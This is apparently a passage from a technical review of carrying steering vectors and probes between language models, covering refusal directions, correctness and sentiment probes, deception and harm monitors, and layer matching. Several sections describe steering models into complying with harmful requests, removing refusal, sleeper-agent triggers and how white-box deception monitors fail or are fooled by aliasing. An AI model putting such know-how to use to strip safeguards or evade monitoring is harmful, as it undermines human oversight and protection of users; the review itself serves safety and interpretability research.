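| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| The same, plus task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Task prompts only | 101 | 87 | 99 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary questions, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| GSM8K arithmetic problems only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
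| Ordinary questions, random source direction | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |

Task prompts are unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool was made for. For refusal, they are 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions that the researchers did not use to build or test the direction. A negative recovery means that the model chose answers less accurately with the carried direction than without it.

The random directions recovered at most 1 per cent of the refusal effect, so this transfer was specific to the refusal direction, unlike Syed's. The steered replies were nearly always coherent. Almost all of the variation in recovery comes from the data used to fit the map. With the same models and the same refusal direction, recovery was 2 per cent when the map was fitted on arithmetic problems, 54 per cent on general questions and 102 per cent on task prompts.

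A similarity score could not have predicted this variation. In a slightly larger set of 17 models, Armstrong and colleagues measured an average linear CKA of 0.84 at mid-depth on the general questions, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the inputs. Since CKA doesn't depend on the map, it is 0.84 whether recovery is 2 per cent or 102 per cent. Recomputing CKA on harmful and harmless prompts would still give a single score for all the maps.

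Pinto raises an objection to any measure like recovery. Pinto compared the effects of steering the same model when it works as an agent and when it answers in chat, and computed the ratio of the two effects at many strengths. In each of five combinations of model and behaviour, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. A ratio measured at one strength may therefore mostly reflect the choice of strength. Armstrong and colleagues partly answer this by also comparing the areas under the curves of refusal against strength, for one random seed. By this measure, recovery is 67 per cent for the general map, 95 per cent with task prompts and 5 per cent for the arithmetic map. The order is the same as at the working strength, but the general map scores higher than it did there.

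Family and size made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred. With task prompts, recovery averaged 102 per cent both within and across families. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, a model 70 times larger. The two smallest targets recovered 97 and 102 per cent, which doesn't fit the threshold of 1.7 billion parameters that Agarwal reported. With only the general map, the target model mattered most, and average recovery ranged from 12 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B to 81 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

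On ARC, however, larger sources did better, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between recovery and the ratio of source size to target size. Sources with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86 per cent or more in every target, while the two smallest recovered anywhere from −25 to 89 per cent. This is probably because the correctness direction barely works in those two models even before transfer, and an accurate map can't make up for that. Steering with that direction lowers the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on ARC from 37 to 34 per cent and raises that of Qwen2.5-1.5B only from 45 to 49.

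### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues explain the effect of the training data with a short proof. They assume that, on all the relevant prompts, the target's activations $y$ are a linear function of the source's activations $x$, so $y=Ax+b$ plus noise that averages to zero. If the source's direction $\delta$ is the difference between two average activations, then the same difference computed from the target's own activations is $A\delta$, up to noise.

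Ridge regression does not recover $A$ exactly. Let $X_c$ be the table of source activations used to fit the map, with one row per prompt and the average subtracted, let $C=X_c^{\top}X_c$, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty on large weights. On average over the noise, the fitted map is

$$AS,\qquad S=C(C+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

so the carried tool is $AS\delta$ instead of $A\delta$.

To see what $S$ does, write $\delta$ in terms of the principal directions $v_i$ of the fitting data, with $a_i=\delta\cdot v_i$. Let $s_i$ be the eigenvalue of $C$ for $v_i$, which measures how much the data vary along that direction. Then

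$$S\delta=\sum_i \frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\,a_i v_i .$$

If the data vary a lot in a direction, say $s_i=9\lambda$, the map keeps 90 per cent of the tool's component there. If $s_i=\lambda$, it keeps half, and if the data don't vary at all, it keeps nothing. Arithmetic problems are all equally harmless, so they hardly vary along the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the map shrinks the tool's component along that direction almost to zero.

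The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that survives:

$$c=\frac{\|S\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

The part that the map loses is $(I-S)\delta$, whose components are $a_i\lambda/(s_i+\lambda)$. Since $s_i^2+\lambda^2\le(s_i+\lambda)^2$, the squared lengths of the kept and lost parts add up to at most $\|\delta\|^2$, and therefore

$$\|(I-S)\delta\|\le\|\delta\|\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

In the target, the error $A(I-S)\delta$ is at most $\|A\|$ times as long, where $\|A\|$ is the most that $A$ stretches any direction. The sine of the angle $\theta$ between the carried and native tools can't exceed the length of the error divided by the length of the native tool, which gives the bound:

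$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\|A\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|A\delta\|}\ge 1 .$$

The factor $\kappa$ is 1 if $A$ stretches the tool as much as it stretches any direction, and larger if $A$ stretches the tool less. In the best case, $\kappa=1$, the bound is $\theta\le\arccos c$. The table gives this bound for the average coverage in three of the conditions above, along with the value of $\kappa$ beyond which the bound allows any angle.

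| Tool and map | $c$ | Largest angle if $\kappa=1$ | Bound is empty if $\kappa$ exceeds | Measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC correctness, general questions | 0.58 | 55° | 1.2 | 16% |
| Refusal, general questions | 0.88 | 28° | 2.1 | 54% |
| Refusal, with task prompts | 0.995 | 6° | 10 | 102% |

The bound is strong only when coverage is nearly complete. The middle row also suggests that $\kappa$ is often well above 1, or that the correspondence between the models isn't quite linear. A vector 28° from the native one has 88 per cent of its length along the native direction. On the average curve of refusals against strength, steering at 88 per cent of the usual strength should preserve roughly 85 per cent of the effect, but the carried directions recovered only 54 per cent. Individual models may respond more abruptly than the average curve.

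Coverage did track refusal recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.67 across 3,500 runs that varied the pair, the map and the random seed. The correlation was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with $c$ of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, while those with $c$ below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent.

These correlations mostly reflect differences between maps. When Armstrong and colleagues trained every map on the general questions and compared pairs of models, the correlation between coverage and refusal recovery was −0.05. This isn't surprising, since $c$ is computed from the source's activations and the tool, and the target affects it only through the choice of $\lambda$. A researcher can use a coverage score to see that the map needs more data, but not to identify a target in which the source's finding fails.

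Coverage scores aren't comparable across tools either. With general questions, the TruthfulQA direction recovered 77 per cent at a coverage of 0.64, whereas the refusal direction recovered almost nothing at a similar score. One reason may be that $c$ counts uniform shrinkage as a loss. If a tool lies entirely along one principal direction with $s_i=\lambda$, its coverage is 0.5, but the carried vector still points in the right direction and rescaling it fully corrects the error.

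Armstrong and colleagues also tried a more direct measure, the map's R² on the prompts that define the tool. Computing it requires running the target on those prompts but no labels. It predicted refusal recovery about as well, with a correlation of 0.74. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, R² on general held-out questions did not predict how many mistakes the intervention corrected. Together, these results suggest that fit is worth checking on the tool's own prompts.

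Coverage also accounts for the collapse between domains that Armstrong and colleagues reported earlier. In the 11 chat models, a map fitted on one of nine domains had an R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the others. One map fitted on all nine domains had an R² of 0.47, so the domains don't need separate maps, as they might if they occupied unrelated subspaces. But a map fitted on eight domains still had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth, so general data from many domains did not make the map reliable in a new one.

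Including the right topic isn't enough either. The general data contained 600 ARC questions, yet recovery on ARC was only 16 per cent. The correctness direction applies to the activation after a question *and* a candidate answer, but the general data contained only questions. Recovery rose to 43 per cent with the candidate answers from ten questions and to 88 per cent with those from 200. Refusal needed much less data, with 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts bringing average recovery to 102 per cent, although the worst of 500 runs recovered only 44 per cent.

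*PRISM (2026)* describes a way to transfer intervention directions from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, using a map fitted only on benign inputs. The method first reduces the smaller model's activations to their leading principal components, so the map sends any part of a direction outside those components to zero. If harmfulness varies little among benign inputs, a direction related to it may lose much of its length, and more benign data would not help.

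### Choosing a source

If no task prompts are available, one can still choose which source to carry a tool from. Since coverage doesn't help with this, Armstrong and colleagues propose a second measure, map KL. They run the target on ordinary questions, replace its activation at the last token with the one the map predicts from the source, and compare the target's predictions for the next token before and after:

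$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{P'(t)} .$$

Here $P(t)$ and $P'(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ without and with the replacement. A low value means that the target's later layers produce similar token probabilities from the translated activation and from the target's own. This is a form of model stitching, and unlike CKA or coverage, it depends on the target's behaviour.

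Across all refusal pairs, map KL correlated at −0.35 with recovery under the general map, but the confidence interval included zero. Some targets have a high KL whatever the source, which obscures the pattern. After correcting for this, the correlation was −0.46, so map KL gives some guidance for choosing a source for a given target. Choosing the source with the lowest KL raised average refusal recovery from 54 to 67 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the best source in hindsight. For correctness, map KL also ranked pairs with different targets, with correlations of −0.64 on ARC and −0.53 on TruthfulQA.

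### What a successful transfer establishes

Armstrong and colleagues interpret the transfer of refusal as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. The algebra of ridge regression gives some reason for caution about the 102 per cent. The carried tool is

$$\sum_i g_i\,y_i,\qquad g_i=x_i\cdot(C+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the centred activations of the source and the target on the $i$-th prompt used to fit the map. So the carried tool is a weighted sum of the target's own activations. The source contributes only the weights $g_i$, and these are essentially the scores that a linear classifier in the source gives each prompt for being harmful or harmless.

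When the map is fitted with task prompts included, the sum gives positive weight to the target's activations on harmful prompts and negative weight to those on harmless ones. The target's native refusal direction is computed in almost the same way. The transfer would therefore work even if the two models had nothing in common except that both distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, provided that this distinction drives refusal in the target. The 54 per cent result from ordinary questions is better evidence of a shared organisation, because that map had to extrapolate from prompts that barely involve harm.

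Carrying a refusal direction does not save any work either. Armstrong and colleagues built a direction in the target model from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and it recovered 97 per cent of the effect, compared with 103 per cent for the carried direction in the same runs. Collecting those prompts already requires knowing which are harmful, and building the direction in the target requires no other labels.

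They see more practical value in the tools that read activations. With 200 unlabelled ARC questions, the carried correctness direction recovered 88 per cent, while the best direction they could find in the target without labels, its leading principal component, did worse than no direction. They estimate that the carried direction is as useful as about 25 labelled questions in the target. With ten film reviews, the carried sentiment probe was 9 points more accurate than a native probe built from ten labelled reviews. However, the leading principal component is a fairly weak baseline, and other unsupervised methods might do better. The labels also stay the same whichever model is used, so anyone who still has the 50 labelled questions behind the source's direction can run them through the target and build the native tool. Carrying a direction therefore saves labels mainly when somebody has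 published it without the data.

The experiment also depended on knowing each target's native direction, which Armstrong and colleagues used to set the steering strength. In Qwen2.5-72B, adding the native refusal direction a quarter or half of the way through the model had no effect, but adding it three-quarters of the way through made the model refuse every harmless prompt, so they moved that target's experiment to the later layer. This is a fair way to test whether a map preserves a direction, but a researcher who had only the carried direction would have had to find the right layer by trial and error.

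Recovery is also calculated by dividing by the native tool's effect, so they left out targets where that tool didn't work. Mistral-7B refused only 9 per cent of harmful prompts before any steering, and its native direction made it refuse only 20 per cent of harmless ones. On ARC they excluded the two smallest models as targets. These exclusions are necessary, but they remove the cases in which the source's finding doesn't hold in the target. The high averages therefore describe how well a tool transfers to models already known to have an equivalent, and don't show how often a new model will have one.

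All the carried tools were single directions. Armstrong and colleagues note that SAE features and circuits remain untested and may need a different kind of map, and that they never steered with the correctness and sentiment directions. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also found that carried directions can remove most of the refusal that the target model's own directions remove. This is a risk, though anyone able to do it could also find the direction in the target itself. The method requires access to the target's activations, so only the developer of an API-only model could fit the map for it. All the models in the study have open weights and date from 2024.

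## Probes carried between models, and whether what they read is used

A steering vector changes a model's activations while a probe only reads them, so a map between two models has to treat them differently. Armstrong and colleagues could use the same map for their correctness and sentiment tools as for their refusal direction because all of them were differences between average activations, but a probe trained in the usual way needs a different rule.

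### Two rules for one pair of models

Suppose a researcher has fitted a forward map $y\approx Ax+b$ from the source model's activations to the target's, and a reverse map $x\approx By+b'$. A steering vector $\delta$ in the source is a difference between activations, so the offset $b$ cancels and the vector becomes $A\delta$ in the target.

A probe computes $w\cdot x$. In the target only $y$ is available, so one first has to estimate $x$ from it:

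$$w\cdot x\approx w\cdot(By+b')=(B^{\top}w)\cdot y+w\cdot b'.$$

The probe therefore becomes $B^{\top}w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old weights. The constant $w\cdot b'$ shifts every score equally. When Chen and colleagues moved SAEs, they used one rule for the decoder directions and the other for the encoder weights.

For example, let the target have the same two coordinates as the source, with the first doubled and the second halved. Then $A=\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ and $B=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$. The direction $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,\tfrac12)$ as a steering vector and $(\tfrac12,2)$ as a probe. The angle between them satisfies

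$$\cos\theta=\frac{2\cdot\frac12+\frac12\cdot 2}{2^2+(\frac12)^2}=\frac{2}{4.25}\approx 0.47,$$

so they are about 62° apart. The carried probe is right because $(\tfrac12,2)\cdot(2x_1,\tfrac12x_2)=x_1+x_2$, which is the source's own score. Using $(2,\tfrac12)$ as the probe would give $4x_1+\tfrac14x_2$ and count the first coordinate 16 times as heavily as the second. The opposite mistake is just as bad. Adding $(\tfrac12,2)$ to the target's activation has the same effect as adding $(\tfrac14,4)$ to the source's, which is almost entirely a push along the second coordinate.

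If the map is a rotation $Q$, the reverse map is $Q^{\top}$, whose transpose is $Q$, so the two rules are the same. They differ only when the map stretches some directions more than others.

Native tools obey the same rules. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activations of two classes, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear probe is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which discounts directions in which members of one class differ a lot among themselves. If the target's activations are exactly $Ax+b$ with $A$ invertible, its mean difference is $A\Delta\mu$, its covariance is $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, and its best probe is

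$$(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}A\Delta\mu=(A^{-1})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

This probe is the source model's best probe, transferred to the target model with the probe rule. When the forward map is applied to the source's mean difference, the result is the target's mean difference, so it detects the concept only as well as the target's mean difference does.

### Reading and steering in three models

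Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text to fit maps in both directions between each pair of chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They then used each map to carry tools for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to the other, for a total of 12 comparisons.

Each probe is evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one or, for sentiment, a positive review higher than a negative one. Chance is 0.5. For truthfulness, the steering effect is how much the vector raises the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

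To compare steering vectors, one has to decide how hard to push along each. Equal lengths won't do, because the same length can barely affect the output in one direction and wreck it in another. Sadeghi and Becker hold the side effect constant instead. They measure it on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences, by comparing the model's next-token probabilities without steering ($p_0$) and with it ($p_T$):

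$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{s\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

They apply each vector at six strengths and interpolate to estimate its effect at a fixed budget of $K$. They interpolate in $\sqrt K$ because $K$ grows roughly with the square of the strength. If a vector has an effect of 0.2 at $K=0.001$ and 0.4 at $K=0.004$, its estimated effect at $K=0.00225$ is 0.3, since $\sqrt{0.00225}$ is halfway between the other two square roots. The budget for each target is the $K$ that the target's own mean difference produces at one chosen strength. This prevents a vector from scoring well merely by disrupting the model more on neutral text, but the vector could still disrupt the task itself more than its $K$ suggests.

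Even within one model, the best probe was never the best steering vector. Probes adjusted for covariance reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the mean difference at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

The table gives each carried tool's performance as a percentage of the native tool's. For probes, the percentage compares how far each AUROC is above chance. The "wrong rule" columns give the results of sending the same probe through the forward map.

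| Source and target | Truth probe | Truth probe, wrong rule | Truth steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment probe, wrong rule | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 62 | 64 | 89 | 84 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 10 | 44 | 86 | −10 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 74 | 54 | 91 | 86 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 10 | 53 | 91 | 17 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 83 | 62 | 91 | 86 | 70 |
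| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 87 | 69 | 91 | 85 | 81 |

The carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their performance. The carried mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect, less than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80 per cent or more as strong sharing and less than 50 per cent as weak. By these criteria, two comparisons show strong sharing of both tools, one shows strong sharing of the probe only, and nine are inconclusive. They therefore report only a tendency.

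The tendency is also weaker than it looks, because AUROC overstates how well a carried probe does when the native probe's score is close to the maximum. When the researchers converted AUROC to a measure of how far apart the two classes' scores are, the carried probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent of the native probes' separation and beat steering in 9 of 12 comparisons. All 12 comparisons involve the same three models, so they aren't independent evidence.

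Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, whose R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Refitting the maps with task prompts included, as Armstrong and colleagues did for refusal, would show how much of the gap between reading and steering remains.

The wrong rule did the most damage in Gemma, where the native mean difference barely detects either concept. When Sadeghi and Becker sent mean differences forward and used them as probes, the probes' accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the target's own mean difference, as the algebra predicts. So Armstrong and colleagues' shortcut is safe only where the target's mean difference is a good probe. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, a pure rotation fitted to the same text carried probes about as well as the proper rule. Rotations can do this even though they fit real pairs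 of models poorly, because AUROC depends only on the order in which one direction ranks the texts.

A carried vector can steer a model without resembling the model's own vector. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, but steered 72 and 70 per cent as strongly. Sadeghi and Becker think most of the length of Gemma's vector lies in directions unrelated to sentiment. A researcher who compared only the cosines would have wrongly concluded that the transfer had failed.

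### Probes for correct answers, harm and deception

The strongest practical reason to carry a probe is to monitor a new model without collecting new labels. Within one model family, this can be very easy. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and applied them, without a map, to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on another model's outputs. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A direction turned by 30° still has 87 per cent of its length along the old one, which can easily be enough to keep the classes apart. The size of the angle didn't predict the change in accuracy.

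Tsatsos also checked whether the probes detect more than alarming words. His training prompts came in contrasting sets, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". On these, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a classifier given only the text. On prompts from other sources, the advantage fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes transferred successfully, but part of what they detect is how harmful a prompt looks.

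Copying a probe between unrelated models fails, as one would expect. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth, and got chance performance. Their own method needs no fitted map. They run a few hundred shared examples $a_1,\dots,a_k$, called anchors, through both models, and describe each new input $x$ by its angles to them:

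$$r_i(x)=\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the model's activations, concatenated across all layers. Since the $i$-th number refers to the same anchor in every model, a probe trained on these numbers in one model applies directly to another. Rotation and uniform rescaling don't affect the angles, but uneven stretching does.

The transferred probes covered three kinds of task: multiple-choice questions, unsafe replies, and whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct, judged after 128 tokens. When the source model was chosen by how well its probe worked on other labelled models, the transferred probes kept on average 85 to 99 per cent of the native probes' AUROC above chance. But some transfers failed. In Llama 3.2 3B, every transferred probe for the correct answer to a two-choice TruthfulQA question performed at about chance, although the model's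 native probe worked well. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the transferred mathematics probe scored 0.52, compared with about 0.79 for a native probe.

In the multiple-choice tasks, probes for the correct answer transferred worse into less accurate models. One plausible explanation is that these probes mostly read which option the model is about to choose. In a model that is nearly always right, the chosen option and the correct one are almost the same label, so training can't distinguish them. The two labels differ more often in a less accurate model, so a probe that reads the choice would be worse at identifying the correct answer there. Probes trained explicitly to read the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, which is consistent with this explanation.

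Their experiment on model size fits this explanation. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 0.68 in that model. Carried to a 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.95, close to the native probe's 0.96. It's hard to see why the probe would score higher in a model it wasn't trained on unless it reads something like the model's choice of answer, which is correct more often in the larger model. Bakker and Louizos see the result as a reason to develop probes on small models, but it could equally be a reason not to rely on those probes when the large model gives a wrong answer.

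A lie detector most needs to work when the model's answer is false, but a probe can fail there even without being transferred between models. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes fitted only where the model was complying had an AUROC near zero when it was deceiving, which means they ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. Probes fitted on both kinds of context reached 1.000, so the information was present. The first probes failed because their training data did not distinguish truth from another label that always agreed with it, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. A perfect map between models would carry this confusion into the target unchanged.

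There is less evidence on transferring deception probes between models. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on sleeper agents, which are models with a backdoor that a trigger activates. Directions that detected the trigger worked across agents built on the same base model, but not across agents built on different base models.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used angles to 48 anchors to carry deception probes between three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The average AUROC was 0.93, and 0.82 when the models also received a different kind of instruction to lie. But the test covered only 24 facts, and the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but it fell sharply for the pairs with Phi-3, in one case from 0.96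 to nearly zero. The padding may have disturbed Phi-3. Since Nyoma told the models to deceive, a probe could also have learned to recognise the instruction.

### Decodable information and used information

A probe that works, whether trained on the model itself or carried from another, may still read information that the model doesn't use. Nyoma tested for this by changing activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the deception direction to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored the truth. The steered model mostly produced nonsense, but a looser criterion had counted all eight attempts as successes because the answers lacked the correct word. Similarly, the direction Syed carried from Ministral to Qwen classified well but hardly changed the replies.

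In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) look for this gap on a larger scale. They ran 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 questions from four benchmarks, and did most of the analysis on the 14 smaller ones. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used the probe to predict whether another model would. The average accuracy was 66 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome.

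This advantage is small, and it may not reflect shared knowledge of correctness. A probe that only detects which benchmark a question comes from could gain as much if the models do worse on some benchmarks than on others. Usama and Chang also don't describe a map between the models, which have different widths, so it isn't clear how they could apply one model's probe to another's activations.

They then removed the directions that the probe uses from each model's activations and counted how many answers changed. On questions that all 14 models had answered correctly, 1.5 per cent of answers changed. There were only five such questions, so this is about one answer in 70 if they tested every model. On questions that at least ten models had answered correctly, an average of 5.5 per cent of answers changed across eight models. Usama and Chang conclude that the shared information about correctness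 has very little influence on the answers.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A two-class probe has a single weight vector, so removing what it uses should remove one direction out of thousands. The model may well hold the same information elsewhere, which training a new probe after the removal would test. A model could also use an estimate of its own correctness to decide whether to answer, without changing which answer it gives.

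Sadeghi and Becker's third concept, "unknown", bears on this possibility. They asked models factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. Their vector was the average activation on questions where none of six attempts was correct, minus the average on the rest. Among questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, adding this vector raised the share they declined by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points. Hardly any wrong answers became correct, so counting only corrected answers would have missed most of the effect. The models had already declined most of the questions without a correct attempt, so the vector may mainly encode the decision to decline. The experiment also shows only that the models respond to the vector when it is added, not that they normally rely on it. When transferred between models,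 the vectors kept 30 to 79 per cent of their effect and the probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of their performance, a clearer gap than for truthfulness or sentiment.

### Whether early layers transfer better than late ones

Usama and Chang split each model at its "decision layer", the first layer where a correctness probe beats chance. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about how models process their input should transfer, but that findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't.

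They transferred no circuit from either part of a model, so this is a prediction. The split is fragile because it depends on where a weak probe first does slightly better than chance. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Even if the score really is low, that wouldn't rule out transfer, because a fitted map can undo the uneven stretching that lowers CKA.

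The indirect-object circuits don't follow the predicted pattern either. The name movers, which act last, appear in both GPT-2 and Pythia, while Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads that begin the process. But the late copy-suppression heads have opposite effects in the two families, so this is too little evidence for a rule about depth in either direction.

The score of 0.875 in early layers, before the decision layer, is weak evidence too, because it is barely above the average CKA of 0.864 that Usama and Chang found between untrained models, which have no learned circuits to transfer. Trained models averaged 0.612. Some of the similarity between untrained models may be the effect of width that Gröger and colleagues corrected for. For unrelated activations spread evenly over 3,000 dimensions, the expected CKA on the 800 questions used here is about $3000/(3000+800)\approx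 0.79$, although uneven activations would score lower. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which isn't inflated in this way, was also higher for untrained models, at 0.59 against 0.44, so part of the similarity is real. That part probably comes from the prompts, since even a random network tends to give similar activations to similar strings of words.

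## Whether similarity scores predict which transfers work

A similarity score might help a researcher decide which transfers to try, even if it can't show that a transfer works. A researcher with one target model and ten possible sources could compute CKA between the target and each source, then start with the highest-scoring source. Transferring the tools from each source and checking which ones work would test whether the scores predict success.

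A convincing check needs many pairs of models and a measured outcome for each pair, such as recovery. It should also test whether the similarity score predicts transfer better than a simple baseline, such as whether the two models belong to the same family. Models from the same family often have high scores, and tools may also transfer easily between them, so a score can look predictive when it only reflects the family. Anyone who chooses a cut-off after seeing the results, such as a CKA of 0.6, should test it on pairs not used to choose it. Armstrong and colleagues compared coverage and map KL with recovery across many pairs, but coverage requires the tool itself and map KL requires a fitted map, while a similarity score requires neither.

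### Choosing the layer

Anyone who transfers a tool between two models has to choose which layers to connect. Chen and colleagues chose them by SVCCA. A simpler rule is relative depth, which connects layers at the same fraction of each model's depth, such as middle to middle. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) compared relative depth with CKA and with a matching learned from data. The comparison covered all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each.

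Their own method, MATCHA, predicts the activations at every layer of one model from those at every layer of the other. Let $X$ be a table of the first model's activations at the last token of a prompt, with one row per layer. MATCHA computes a table of weights

$$\alpha(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $Q$ and $W_K$ are learned and $d$ is the number of columns in each. The entry $\alpha_{\ell j}$ says how much layer $j$ of the first model contributes to the prediction for layer $\ell$ of the second, and each row sums to 1. A linear map and a small neural network, shared by all layers, then convert the mixture $\alpha(X)X$ into the second model's space. Sudakov and colleagues trained all of this on about a thousand general prompts.

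For the relative-depth version, they replaced $\alpha$ with a fixed table that has a single 1 in each row. For the CKA version, they computed CKA between every pair of layers and applied a softmax to each row of scores.

They tested the maps by carrying a refusal direction $v$ from a source to a target. One map, $F$, takes the target's activations $Y$ into the source's space, and another, $G$, goes back. They edited one layer in the source's space and added the resulting difference to the target's activations:

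$$\Delta Y=G\big(F(Y)+v\big)-G\big(F(Y)\big).$$

Subtracting the second term prevents the maps' errors from being counted as steering. The researchers then counted how often the target model complied with harmful requests from three standard collections. They also transferred probes that predict whether a model will answer a trivia question correctly.

The table gives averages over the 42 pairs. The "match" column shows how often the predicted activation was closer to the true one than to the activation for any other prompt.

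| Layer matching | Match | Probe AUROC | Steering, AdvBench | Steering, HarmBench | Steering, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 59% | 0.59 | 38% | 50% | 42% |
| Relative depth | 72% | 0.66 | 31% | 43% | 35% |
| Learned (MATCHA) | 83% | 0.68 | 43% | 56% | 49% |

CKA did clearly worse than relative depth at predicting activations and transferring probes. For steering, Sudakov and colleagues say relative depth was second only to their own method, but in their results for individual pairs, CKA beat relative depth by about seven percentage points.

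Most of this lead seems to come from a technical fault in the relative-depth version. In eight pairs, its success rate was identical at two different steering strengths and stayed below 5 per cent on AdvBench, so the steering probably had no effect. In all eight, the source had more layers than the target. If each target layer draws on only one source layer, some of the source's layers go unused, and an edit to one of those never reaches the target. Six of the eight vectors came from Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, and the relative-depth formula skips one of its middle layers when the target is any other model in the study. The CKA version can't fail this way because a softmax gives every layer some weight.

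In the other 34 pairs, CKA and relative depth had similar success rates, at 41 and 38 per cent on AdvBench and 52 per cent each on HarmBench. CKA did better in 18 of these pairs on AdvBench and worse in 16, sometimes by a wide margin. When the vector was transferred from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, relative depth succeeded 69 per cent of the time and CKA 37 per cent. From Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama-3.2-3B, relative depth succeeded 9 per cent of the time and CKA 95 per cent. In the eight faulty pairs, an older method called Command-V averaged 42 per cent on AdvBench, compared with 26 per cent for CKA. Command-V also uses relative depth, but it fits a separate linear map for each pair of layers. These results give little reason to prefer CKA to relative depth.

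They are also a poor test of what most people mean by matching layers with CKA, which is picking the highest-scoring layer. CKA lies between 0 and 1, so an ordinary softmax gives a layer that scores 1 only $e\approx 2.7$ times the weight of one that scores 0. A layer that scores 0.9 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. The CKA version therefore mixes all the layers almost equally, which may explain why it predicts individual activations so badly. Picking the best layer might have worked better, although MATCHA's predictions got worse when Sudakov and colleagues restricted it to one layer at a time.

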